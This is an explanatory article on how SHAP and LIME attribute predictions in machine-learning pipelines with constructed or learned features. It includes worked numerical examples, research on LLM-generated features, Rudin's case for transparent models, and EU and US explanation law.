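# When models with learned features need SHAP or LIME, and how reliable the explanations are

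## Learned features, SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each method gives the features behind the prediction scores, called attributions, for how far each feature pushed the output up or down. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, the bank can use either method to see how much the applicant's debt and income each raised or lowered that figure. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning they are run on an existing model. In their general form, they feed the model inputs and record its outputs, so they don't need access to its internals.

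*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The two methods now dominate the field. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) compared ten popular explanation tools by their GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and SHAP and LIME had the most.

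### From raw inputs to features

A raw input is a value as it stands in the records: a person's age, debt or postcode. Many models for tabular data never receive it in that form. A preparation step T turns the raw inputs into the columns that the final model g takes in, its model-ready features. The prediction for a person with raw inputs x is then

f(x) = g(T(x))

and T and g together make up the pipeline.

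Some kinds of T produce columns that a person can still read. Scaling changes the units, so an age of 52 becomes 1.0 if the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 12. Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in, so 52 becomes "50 to 59". One-hot encoding gives each value of a category its own yes-or-no column. If a country has three regions, an applicant from the south might become 0, 1, 0. Ratios and products combine columns. For example, dividing a debt of 30,000 by an income of 40,000 gives 0.75. These are all constructed features, which are values that a rule computes from raw inputs. A person may have written the rule, a search program may have found it after trying thousands of combinations, or a language model may have proposed it.

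Other kinds of T learn numbers that have no ready-made names. Principal component analysis replaces correlated columns with weighted sums of them, choosing the first sum to capture as much of the variation as a single sum can. A first component might be 0.60 × income + 0.60 × savings + 0.53 × home value, after scaling all three. An analyst could loosely call this component "wealth", but the seventh component can seldom be named even loosely. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress a row into a narrow middle layer and reconstruct the row from it. The middle-layer numbers, say 8 in place of 40 columns of account history, then serve as features. An embedding gives each member of a category a learned list of numbers. A postcode might become 16 coordinates, and postcodes with similar patterns in the training data tend to end up close together. Components, middle-layer numbers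 and embedding coordinates are all called latent features.

SHAP and LIME can explain f in terms of the raw inputs x, or g in terms of the model-ready features T(x).

### The Shapley value

SHAP's scores are additive, which means that the scores and a reference value sum to the prediction. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 15%, compared with an average of 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1. Infinitely many other sets of three numbers also sum to 5, so SHAP uses Shapley's formula to determine the scores.

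In a cooperative game, v(S) stands for what a coalition S of players can earn without the others. For a model, the players are features. A coalition is a subset of features kept at the explained case's values while the rest count as absent, and v(S) is the model's output in that state. With F for the full set of features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

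where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes by joining S. The first is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when all the features line up in random order. So φᵢ is the difference the feature makes on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

Shapley justified the formula as the only one that satisfies three axioms, which Sobolev sets out in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Efficiency requires that if only certain players ever affect what a coalition earns, those players share exactly what they earn together. The scores therefore sum to the total, and a player who never changes what a coalition earns gets zero. Symmetry requires that relabeling the players leave each player's score unchanged, so interchangeable players get equal scores. Linearity requires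 that a player's score in the sum of two games equal the sum of that player's scores in each game.

Lundberg and Lee adapted these to models. They require that the scores sum to the prediction (local accuracy), that a missing feature score zero (missingness), and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition (consistency). They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. This uniqueness holds only for a given v, which depends on what "absent" means.

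Most models cannot run with an input missing, so, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes, anyone who scores features by removing them has to choose how to represent a missing feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, as different ways of simulating the removal of features. SHAP usually replaces the missing feature's value with values from background data, such as the training set or a sample of it, and averages the resulting predictions.

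A case with two features and one background row is small enough to do by hand. Let T divide debt by income, and let g multiply the ratio by 40 to give a risk of default in percent. The applicant owes 30,000 and earns 40,000. The person in the background row owes 10,000 and earns 50,000. There are four coalitions:

| Kept at the applicant's value | Debt | Income | Ratio | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
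| neither | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.20 | 8% |
| debt | 30,000 | 50,000 | 0.60 | 24% |
| income | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 10% |
| debt and income | 30,000 | 40,000 | 0.75 | 30% |

Two features can be ordered in two ways, so each order has a weight of one half. Debt adds 16 points if it comes first (8 to 24) and 20 if it comes second (10 to 30), which averages to 18. Income adds 2 points if it comes first (8 to 10) and 6 if it comes second (24 to 30), which averages to 4. The averages sum to 22, the full change from 8 to 30. The results depend on the order because the model divides debt by income, so the same extra 20,000 of debt adds more points when income is smaller. The formula splits that joint effect evenly between the two features. A tool that explained g instead of f would give all 22 points to g's only feature, the ratio.

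If the background row is instead someone who owes 45,000 and earns 50,000, with a predicted risk of 36%, the same arithmetic gives debt −13.5 and income +7.5, for a total of −6. The applicant and the model haven't changed, but the applicant's debt now lowers the predicted risk because it is compared with a larger debt instead of a smaller one. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) makes the general point that Shapley values explain a prediction in contrast to a distribution of background points.

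With both rows in the background data, each score is the average of its two values, 2.25 for debt and 5.75 for income. Their sum, 8, is the gap between the applicant's 30% and the background mean of 22%. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the averaging works for any number of rows, as long as the stand-in values are chosen without regard to the features that stay (marginal filling) rather than to be plausible alongside them (conditional filling). Income now has a larger score than debt only because the background rows changed. For this reason, *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that people should choose these rows to fit the question they are asking, instead of treating them as a detail of the software.

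The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so for models with more than a handful of features, SHAP programs mostly use shortcuts or estimates instead of computing the full sum.

### How LIME works

LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near the case being explained, and reports the simple model's coefficients. The details given here for tabular data follow *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), which analyses the default version for tables in depth.

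1. Perturb the case. The program makes altered copies of it, 5,000 by default for a table. For a text, it deletes words at random. For a table, it cuts each numerical column at its quartiles into four bins, picks one bin at random in every column, and draws a value from inside that bin.
2. Query the model. Each altered copy goes through f, and the program records the prediction.
3. Weight the copies by proximity. A copy that resembles the case counts for more. In a table, the weight falls with the number of columns in which the copy has landed in a different bin from the case.
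4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted copies. Its inputs are ones and zeros: 1 if the word is still there, or if the column is still in the case's own bin, and 0 otherwise. "Sparse" means that only a few features get a coefficient other than zero.
5. Read off the coefficients. A line of the result might be "debt between 20,000 and 35,000: +0.12".

As a formula, with h for the simple model (g already stands for the final model in the pipeline), LIME looks for the h that minimises

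L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h), where L(f, h, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − h(z′) ]²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its description in ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, and the kernel width sets how quickly. L is the weighted squared error of the simple model, and Ω(h) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to forbid more than K non-zero coefficients. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they first select K features with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares. The LIME software lets the user choose the number of copies and the maximum number of features. By default, it fits the simple model by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

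The distinction between z and z′ matters for models with learned features. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a text classifier may use word embeddings, which people cannot read, while the explanation is based only on which words are present. LIME deletes words from the text itself and runs the whole pipeline on what remains. In one of their demonstrations, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

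LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses one particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values.

### What the two kinds of score measure

A SHAP value is in the units of the model's output, so it is in percentage points if the model outputs a probability and in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) if the model outputs log-odds, as some do. A LIME coefficient is the effect of being in a bin if the program has binned the column, and a local slope otherwise.

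Without bins, LIME coefficients are usually read as slopes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes them as approximate local marginal effects, and Salih and colleagues interpret each one as the change in the outcome per unit of the feature, with the other features held fixed. For the applicant above, a linear model fitted very close by would rise by 1 point for each extra 1,000 of debt and fall by 0.75 points for each extra 1,000 of income. The slope for income is therefore negative, while its SHAP value was +4. Both signs are correct, because more income lowers the risk and this applicant has less income than the person in the background row. Reading one kind of score as the other would give the wrong sign.

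It is less clear how far the size of a slope can be trusted. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a theoretical study of a simplified tabular LIME, found that the coefficients roughly track the model's slopes if the kernel is not too wide. But their magnitude also depends on the kernel width, and the paper advises against reading much into the exact values.

When LIME sorts feature values into bins, as it does by default for tables, the coefficient compares two averages. Garreau and von Luxburg derive it for a wide kernel, which weights all the copies almost equally. Their expression simplifies to the model's average output when the feature falls in the case's bin minus its average output when the feature falls in any other bin. The result is in output units, as with SHAP, but it doesn't depend on the feature's exact value within the bin.

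In a linear model, suppose risk rises by 0.5 points per 1,000 of debt, and debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40,000. SHAP with marginal filling multiplies 0.5 by the applicant's debt minus the mean of 20,000, in thousands, so an applicant who owes 22,000 gets +1 and one who owes 29,000 gets +4.5. LIME puts both in the bin from 20,000 to 30,000, compares that bin's average risk with the average of the other three bins, and gives each applicant about +3.3, apart from sampling noise. Because the two predictions differ by 3.5 points but the explanations are the same, LIME's scores cannot sum to the prediction for both applicants.

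### What "reliable" can mean

Critics of SHAP and LIME have tested whether explanations are faithful, stable, and understandable to people, as the review by Wang and colleagues shows. An explanation that passes one of these tests may still fail the others.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model uses, as shown by a stated test. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the explained case. They concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even near that case, there may be no faithful sparse linear explanation. They suggest measuring how far the explanation departs from the model on altered copies of the case and showing the result to the user. A faithful explanation can still describe a model that is wrong about the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to give pneumonia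 patients with asthma a lower risk because such patients in the training data had received more aggressive care. A faithful explanation of that model would list asthma as protective.

An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same when someone runs the tool again or changes a detail that should not matter. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on one case give somewhat different coefficients, and Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran it 100 times per case to show the spread. Making an explanation more stable can also make it less faithful. LIME's bins keep the explanation steady while a case moves within a bin, even though the prediction may be changing. The explanation can then jump when the case crosses a boundary.

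How well people can understand the scores depends on the reader and the features. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical SHAP output for a forecast of household electricity use: lag_1 +0.23, weekofyear −0.15, holiday_count +0.08. Even if these scores were perfectly faithful and identical on every run, a homeowner would struggle to see from them that last week's high consumption is pushing the forecast up. Learned features are harder to understand than constructed ones like these, because a feature such as the third coordinate of an autoencoder usually can't be put into plain words the way lag_1 can.

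## When a model needs a separate explanation tool

People use SHAP and LIME on models that they can't read directly. Whether a pipeline needs either tool depends on whether the person who receives the explanation can understand the model-ready features, and whether that person can read the model g that combines them. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Transparent model | Opaque model |
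|---|---|---|
| Readable features | A small tree on a ratio. No tool needed. | Boosted trees on named columns. SHAP or LIME on those columns. |
| Unreadable features | A linear model on an autoencoder's outputs. The formula is visible, but its terms mean nothing to the reader. | Boosted trees on text embeddings. SHAP or LIME on the raw inputs, or different features. |

### The four combinations

Some models are simple enough to understand without a separate explanation tool. In the balance-scale dataset, an old benchmark, each row gives the weight on either side of a scale and its distance from the middle, and the task is to predict whether the scale tips left, tips right or balances. *Knowledge-Informed Automatic Feature Extraction via Collaborative Large Language Model Agents* (Brådland, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 85.6% on the four raw columns for XGBoost, a popular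 program that adds up many small decision trees (boosted trees). With a single constructed feature, found by the paper's system of language models, accuracy reached 100%. A natural candidate for that feature is left weight × left distance minus right weight × right distance. Given that column, a tree with two splits is enough, because the scale tips left when the value is above zero, tips right when it is below zero and balances at zero. Anyone can read these rules directly from the tree, so SHAP would add nothing.

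Credit scoring is less tidy, but a credit model can also be understood without a separate explanation tool. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), a language model wrote ten yes-or-no conditions about an applicant's credit report, and a logistic regression gave each condition a weight. The largest weight, 0.652, belongs to "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which roughly means using more than 40% of the available card credit. Meeting that condition multiplies the odds of being classed as a risk by about 1.9. SHAP with marginal filling would take the condition's contribution for an applicant and subtract its average over the background rows. If half of those rows meet the condition, an applicant who meets it gets +0.326 and one who doesn't gets −0.326, in log-odds. These values can be a convenient way to present the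 model, but the weights already show what it does.

SHAP and LIME are worth using when people can understand a model's features but can't follow how the model combines them. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) trained boosted trees to predict whether readers would find an Amazon book review helpful. Some of the features were categories that a language model had defined and a cheaper one had filled in, such as how closely the reviewer seems to have inspected the book. No one can follow a prediction through all those trees, but SHAP can summarize it as a short list of feature contributions. For one review, these included +0.36 for engaging with ideas and arguments, +0.18 for deep inspection and +0.09 for the five-star rating.

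Tabular foundation models belong in the same cell. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst gives it the labelled rows and the new case, and it predicts without further training. The inputs are ordinary columns such as age and debt, so their names are readable, but the learned features are inside the network, which has no short list of splits or coefficients to inspect.

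If the boosted trees receive a sentence embedding instead of named categories, SHAP can still score every column, but Barlier and Skrlj point out that the most specific label available is something like "Dimension 14". The user can either run the tool on the whole pipeline f, as LIME does when it deletes words from a text, or build different features.

A linear model on latent features is the easiest case to misjudge, because linear models have a reputation for being interpretable. Suppose a lender computes

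score = 0.4 × z₃ − 0.9 × z₇

where z₃ and z₇ are two of the numbers with which an autoencoder summarises 40 columns of account history. For an applicant with z₃ = 1.2 and z₇ = −0.8, the two terms contribute 0.48 and 0.72. Anyone can check that arithmetic, and no one can tell from it what the applicant did. The difficulty has moved from g into T. Running SHAP on g returns the same two contributions, shifted by their averages, and still calls them z₃ and z₇. Principal components are a milder case, because multiplying their weights through turns the model back into a linear formula in income, savings and so on. An autoencoder with nonlinear layers allows no such shortcut.

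### Hand-written features can be unreadable too

Features that aren't latent can also confuse people. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on five projects in which they brought models or explanations to experts with no background in machine learning.

In the clearest case, social workers used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a lasso, one of the easiest kinds to read, but it used more than 400 features, which people had chosen by hand and worded in plain language. In a series of user studies, the social workers saw how much each feature had contributed to a score, and most of their confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about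 food aid, seemed irrelevant to the risk. One expert couldn't imagine why missing birth dates for two parents should lower the risk.

In the hospital project, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience looked at predictions of five kinds of complication after heart surgery. Zytek and colleagues gave them SHAP scores and found that some aggregated features, such as mean heart rate, were less clear than the original signal. Security analysts worked with a model that flagged computers that might be in contact with an attacker, using features such as the number of failed DNS requests (lookups of internet addresses). They also found the original log entries more useful, because they had to see which addresses a computer had looked up.

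Instructors and course designers in online education had the opposite preference. They found a summary such as "participation" more useful than separate counts of videos and homework, provided they could see what went into it. In the fifth project, six experts were checking satellite sensor data for anomalies. They needed to know which values were real measurements and which a program had filled in.

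These are accounts of projects, not experiments that changed only the features. Still, the clinicians and the instructors wanted opposite things, so it makes little sense to call a feature readable without saying for whom.

Zytek and colleagues also separate several properties that people tend to run together:

- A column called "x12" is not even readable.
- "log(humidity)" is readable, but few people can reason about the logarithm of humidity.
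- "Parents missing date of birth" is perfectly understandable, but a social worker has no reason to think it bears on abuse.
- "Test grade over time" clearly comes from test grades, but nobody could recompute it, because it might be a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

The first question is therefore stricter than it looks, because a reader may need to know what a feature refers to, why it should matter and how to get it from the record.

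Size complicates the second question, because a reader can check ten weights but hardly 400, even if every one is visible.

### What automated construction does to readability

Older programs for building features apply a fixed set of operations to the columns and keep the features that help. Deep Feature Synthesis, which James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni introduced in 2015, follows the links between tables and stacks operations along them. For example, it can compute the total price of each order, then average those totals for each customer. The autofeat library (2019) tries powers, logarithms, products and ratios, then selects among them with sparse linear models. OpenFE (2023) generates many combinations and ranks them by how much they improve boosted trees.

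One step of this kind often produces something sensible, such as debt divided by income. Three steps can produce √debt × log(age) / income, which is easy to compute but isn't a measure loan officers use. The search selects features for accuracy, whether or not they mean anything. It can also produce far too many columns. *SymbolLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which autofeat generated 2 features and OpenFE generated 1,436, with nearly the same scores (79.75 and 79.53).

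CAAFE changed the method in 2023 by using a language model. The program gives the language model descriptions of the columns, has it write code for a new column, and keeps the column if validation results improve. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 across 14 datasets. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A later system, LLM-FE, keeps a collection of feature programs and prompts the language model to improve on the best of them.

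Thompson, Ştefănescu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering*, use SHAP during the search for features, before anyone asks for an explanation. Their program maintains 20 sets of 15 features. In each of nine rounds, it trains XGBoost on every set and scores the features with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models. It keeps the three best sets unchanged and creates four new ones from pairs of parent sets, with high-scoring features more likely to be chosen. A language model writes the other 13 sets after seeing earlier features and their scores.

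With three already nearly solved datasets excluded, the median gain in test accuracy was 2.20% of the starting accuracy, compared with 0.82% for LLM-FE. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that part of that lead may come from a much newer language model. SHAP helped only modestly. Picking features by SHAP score in the mixing step, rather than at random, gave better test results on 11 of 24 datasets, worse on 8 and equal on 5. The search also overfits small tables. On a dataset of 736 rows, validation accuracy rose by 20.29% while test accuracy fell by 6.76%.

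Gains look smaller still when competing methods are tested under equal conditions. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 configurations of language-model feature construction this way. The best one raised the accuracy of a random forest (a model that averages many trees) by an average of 0.86 percentage points across the classification datasets. When the new columns were given to AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines several kinds of model, the best language-model configuration added 0.13 points, less than the 0.31 points added by the much older autofeat.

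Their results on the poker dataset suggest a reason. The random forest identified 73.9% of hands correctly from the suits and ranks of the five cards, and the best constructed features raised its accuracy by about 26 percentage points. AutoGluon did not improve with features built the same way, presumably because its models had already learned to identify the hands from the raw cards.

Results with TabPFN are similar but less uniform. Cheng and colleagues' features changed its accuracy by −0.03 to +0.56 points on four classification datasets, but cut its error on one regression task by about 10%. They report an average improvement of 2.5 points on four Kaggle competitions.

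This is a reason to check whether a model that has to be explained needs its constructed features. If a strong model does about as well on the raw inputs, dropping the constructed features leaves one less layer to explain. But a small tree can use a feature such as "three of a kind" and has no practical way to build one, so a transparent model may only be possible with good constructed features.

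### Whether language-model features stay readable

The usual claim is that language models produce meaningful features because they know what the columns stand for. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Mahesh and colleagues had a language model write short yes-or-no rules in Python about start-up founders, such as whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had already sold a company or taken one public. A logistic regression then weighted the rules. The only argument that these rules are meaningful is that they are easy to read, and the arguments for the other systems are similar.

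| Work | Reported result | Support for the claim that people can read the features |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | Median test gain of 2.20% | Assertion |
| Brådland and colleagues | Best on 12 of 19 classification datasets | Discussion of examples |
| Cheng and colleagues | −0.03 to +0.56 points with TabPFN | Assertion and a named example |
| Barlier and Skrlj | AUC up by 0.020 to 0.078 over the table columns alone | SHAP rankings and a sample explanation |
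| Butler and colleagues | 69.0% on credit risk, against 65.3% for a first draft of the features | Printed list of all ten features |
| Mahesh and colleagues | Precision of 37.5%, where 9% of founders succeed | Printed rules |

None of these papers bases its case on a test of whether readers could explain or use the features. Barlier and Skrlj come closest to a measurement, since their language-model features ranked first by SHAP on all three datasets. But a high rank shows that the model uses a feature, and people may still not understand it. One of the top features, "sem_content_materiality_focus", records whether a reviewer is mainly discussing ideas, events, exercises or the physical book, which few people would guess from the name.

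Researchers also disagree about how interpretable the same system is. Mahesh and colleagues rate CAAFE's interpretability as "Low", while Cheng and colleagues say that language-model methods in general have semantic interpretability, but neither group measured interpretability.

*Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a study in which participants saw SHAP scores for the original columns of an airline satisfaction dataset and then built new features, in some groups together with a language model. The study compared how well the features performed, how long the work took and how the participants experienced it. We learn from it about people who make features, but much less about people who read explanations that use the finished features.

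Even before language models, researchers rarely tested with users whether features were interpretable. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Of these, 49 claimed to produce such features, and only one measured interpretability with users, by asking 35 people to calculate a feature's value from its formula. The child-welfare project gives another reason to doubt such claims, because people wrote its features in plain language and the features still caused most of the problems. Some of Butler and colleagues' credit features could have the same problem. One refers to the "last illegal trade", and an applicant may not know that a "trade" in a credit report is an account.

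When a language model also fills in the values, T has a readable output but an opaque inside. The definition of "deep inspection" may be clear, but a neural network that no one can read determines whether a given review qualifies. Butler and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated language model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and they recommend checking the extracted values separately from the final accuracy. The Python rules of Mahesh and colleagues avoid this problem because the same founder always gets the same answer and anyone can rerun the code, but their method requires structured records.

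### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on tools like SHAP and LIME. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, she argued that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it. She also disputed that transparency reduces accuracy when the data are structured and the features meaningful. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

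The first argument seems too strong to me as a general claim about explanations; a summary can leave things out without saying anything false.

 The second argument matters more in practice, because it is about what a team gives up.

Some recent results support Rudin's view. On the founder data, the weighted rules of Mahesh and colleagues had a precision of 37.5%, against 30.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. On a measure that combines precision with the share of successes found, the rules scored 25.0% and GPT-4o scored 25.7%, which is nearly equal. On credit risk, the ten conditions of Butler and colleagues scored 69.0%. The language model that wrote them scored 50.7% when it judged applicants itself, because it called most of them risky. In both cases, the main comparison was with a language model answering directly. Boosted trees trained on the same columns would have been a harder test.

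The reply to Rudin is that some tasks, most clearly those involving text, lose accuracy without learned features. Barlier and Skrlj first gave their boosted trees the table columns plus ten readable features, then added 100 latent ones from word counts and sentence embeddings. AUC rose from 0.764 to 0.769 for Kickstarter projects, from 0.837 to 0.851 for book reviews and from 0.932 to 0.970 for Stack Overflow questions. More readable features might have closed some of the gap. Butler and colleagues' transparent model also did worse at sorting news stories by topic, scoring 81.3% against the language model's 89.7%.

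These results conflict with Rudin less than they seem to, since her claim is about structured data with meaningful columns. For an ordinary table, it makes sense to build the best transparent model first and measure how far it falls short of the opaque one. A separate explanation tool is a lot of extra work for a gain of half a point, but the opaque model may be worth that work if the gap is four points and errors have serious consequences.

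### Legal duties to explain

The law can require an explanation whichever model a team chooses. Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone operator to refuse a customer a contract. The company has to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. The requirement to be intelligible also counts against handing over a simple formula in unnamed latent features. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority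 or court weighs that claim against the customer's right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI, including credit scoring. The Act adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, so the amended timetable is worth checking before relying on Article 86. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific principal reasons, and failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as one. Butler and colleagues designed their ten conditions with such notices in mind, but they say legal validity would require separate audits for fairness and for features that stand in for protected traits.

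## Choosing which features the explanation is stated in

A team that needs SHAP or LIME still has to decide which features to score. It can score the model-ready features, the raw inputs, groups of columns, or named concepts such as "payment reliability". It can also score one set of features and convert the result to another, which is quicker but less safe. The choice can change which feature ranks highest, even if the model, the applicant and the prediction stay the same.

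### One applicant, two rankings

Suppose a lender computes the ratio z = debt / income and then

risk = 100z − 0.5 × income + 30

where money is in thousands and risk is in percent. An applicant who owes 20 and earns 40 has a ratio of 0.5 and a risk of 60%. The background data consist of one person, who owes 10 and earns 50, and so has a ratio of 0.2 and a risk of 25%. SHAP has 35 points to divide.

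The final model g takes two columns, the ratio and the income. It is linear in both, so each column's score is its weight times the difference between the two people's values. The ratio gets 100 × (0.5 − 0.2) = +30 and income gets −0.5 × (40 − 50) = +5.

To explain the whole pipeline f in raw inputs, SHAP mixes the two people's debts and incomes and recomputes the ratio each time:

| Kept at the applicant's value | Debt | Income | Ratio | Risk |
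|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 25% |
| debt | 20 | 50 | 0.40 | 45% |
| income | 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 35% |
| debt and income | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 60% |

Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, which averages to +22.5. Income adds 10 or 15, which averages to +12.5.

Income affects the risk both directly and through the ratio. The +12.5 covers both effects, but the +5 covers only the direct one, because SHAP varies income while holding the ratio fixed when it explains g.

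One shortcut is to explain g and then divide the ratio's 30 points equally between debt and income, which gives debt 15 points and income 15 + 5 = 20.

| Method | Ratio | Debt | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain g | +30 | | +5 | 35 |
| Explain f | | +22.5 | +12.5 | 35 |
| Explain g, then split the ratio equally | | +15 | +20 | 35 |

The equal split ranks income above debt, the reverse of their ranking for the whole pipeline. Debt has a larger effect on the ratio here than income does. If the background person had the applicant's debt, their ratio would double from 0.2 to 0.4, but with the applicant's income it would rise only to 0.25.

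At least one commercial product, H2O.ai's Driverless AI, which builds features and models automatically, uses this shortcut by default. Its guide, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, gives the example of a feature built from age and income with a Shapley value of 5, which the program splits into 2.5 for each. The guide calls these values approximations and says that the method assumes the inputs are independent. But independence isn't enough to make the equal split reliable. It gets the order wrong even in the loan example, where correlation plays no part because there is only one background row. Users can instead switch on a method that runs SHAP on the original features.

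A blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center warns that scores converted from preprocessed features will probably no longer sum to the right total. The total is worth checking, but splitting each score equally among the original features preserves it and still gives wrong scores. Redistributing the final model's scores does not explain the whole pipeline.

The first two rows in the table answer different questions, so neither is wrong. Explaining g shows what the final model responds to. A developer who suspects the model relies too heavily on the ratio needs the +30, and a loan officer may prefer it too, since lenders often think in such ratios. Explaining f shows what difference the recorded data make, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know.

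Even a score in raw inputs doesn't give the exact effect of a particular change. If the applicant earned 50 with the same debt, the risk would fall by 15 points, from 60% to 45%. The score of 12.5 is the average of that effect and the 10-point effect of the same income difference at the lower debt. Running the pipeline on the changed record gives the exact effect.

The choice also affects LIME. When LIME is fitted without bins and very close to the applicant, its slope for income is −0.5 points per thousand for g and −1.75 for f. The slope is steeper for f because extra income also lowers the ratio.

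### Running the tool on the whole pipeline

To explain f in raw inputs, a team wraps T and g in a single function:

1. Fit T and g on the training data, then freeze both. The means used for scaling, the category lists and the component weights have to stay as they were in training.
2. Write a function that takes rows of raw inputs, applies T and returns g's prediction.
3. Give the explanation tool this function, the raw background rows and the raw record of the case.

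The tool then changes the debt and the income, and T computes the ratio. This works with any T that can process a new row, including an autoencoder. It doesn't require converting latent features back into raw inputs, because the data only pass forward through T.

It does require T to handle artificial rows, such as one that combines "never employed" with ten years in the current job. T might crash on such a row or silently fill in a default. If T uses a customer number to look up an account history, altering the number swaps in someone else's history, so the history itself should be the raw input. T should also give the same output each time it gets the same input. When a language model fills in a feature, it may classify the same review differently on two calls, and that variation affects the scores. Every altered copy also needs another call to the model, which adds to the cost.

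Wrapping rules out some faster methods. TreeSHAP, for example, can't compute attributions through an arbitrary T, so the team usually has to use a slower general method.

A team that compares explanations of f and g should use the same people as background data for both, because the choice of people also affects the scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress this dependence in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

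### Scoring several columns together

Few readers want a separate score for every column that one-hot encoding produces. A single score for the category can come from adding up the columns' scores, or from treating the columns as one player from the start, so that SHAP keeps or replaces them together.

Adding up the values for the region columns can give a different answer from treating region as a single player. Suppose a tree adds 12 points to the risk if the "north" column is 0, the "south" column is 1 and income is below 45. The applicant is from the south and earns 40, while the background person is from the north and earns 50. The 12 points appear only when all three columns have the applicant's values, so each column gets 4. Adding up the two region columns gives 8 for region and leaves 4 for income. If region is a single player, region and income get 6 each.

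The formula splits joint effects evenly, so region gets two shares when it enters as two columns, and the extra share comes out of income's. The choice therefore also affects features outside the group, as *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) notes about merging variables in general.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that treating a categorical feature's encoded columns as one player gives the same Shapley values as using the original feature. They call the common practice of summing the columns' separate Shapley values "generally not justified and false". In one of their examples, the sum often had the opposite sign from the correct value.

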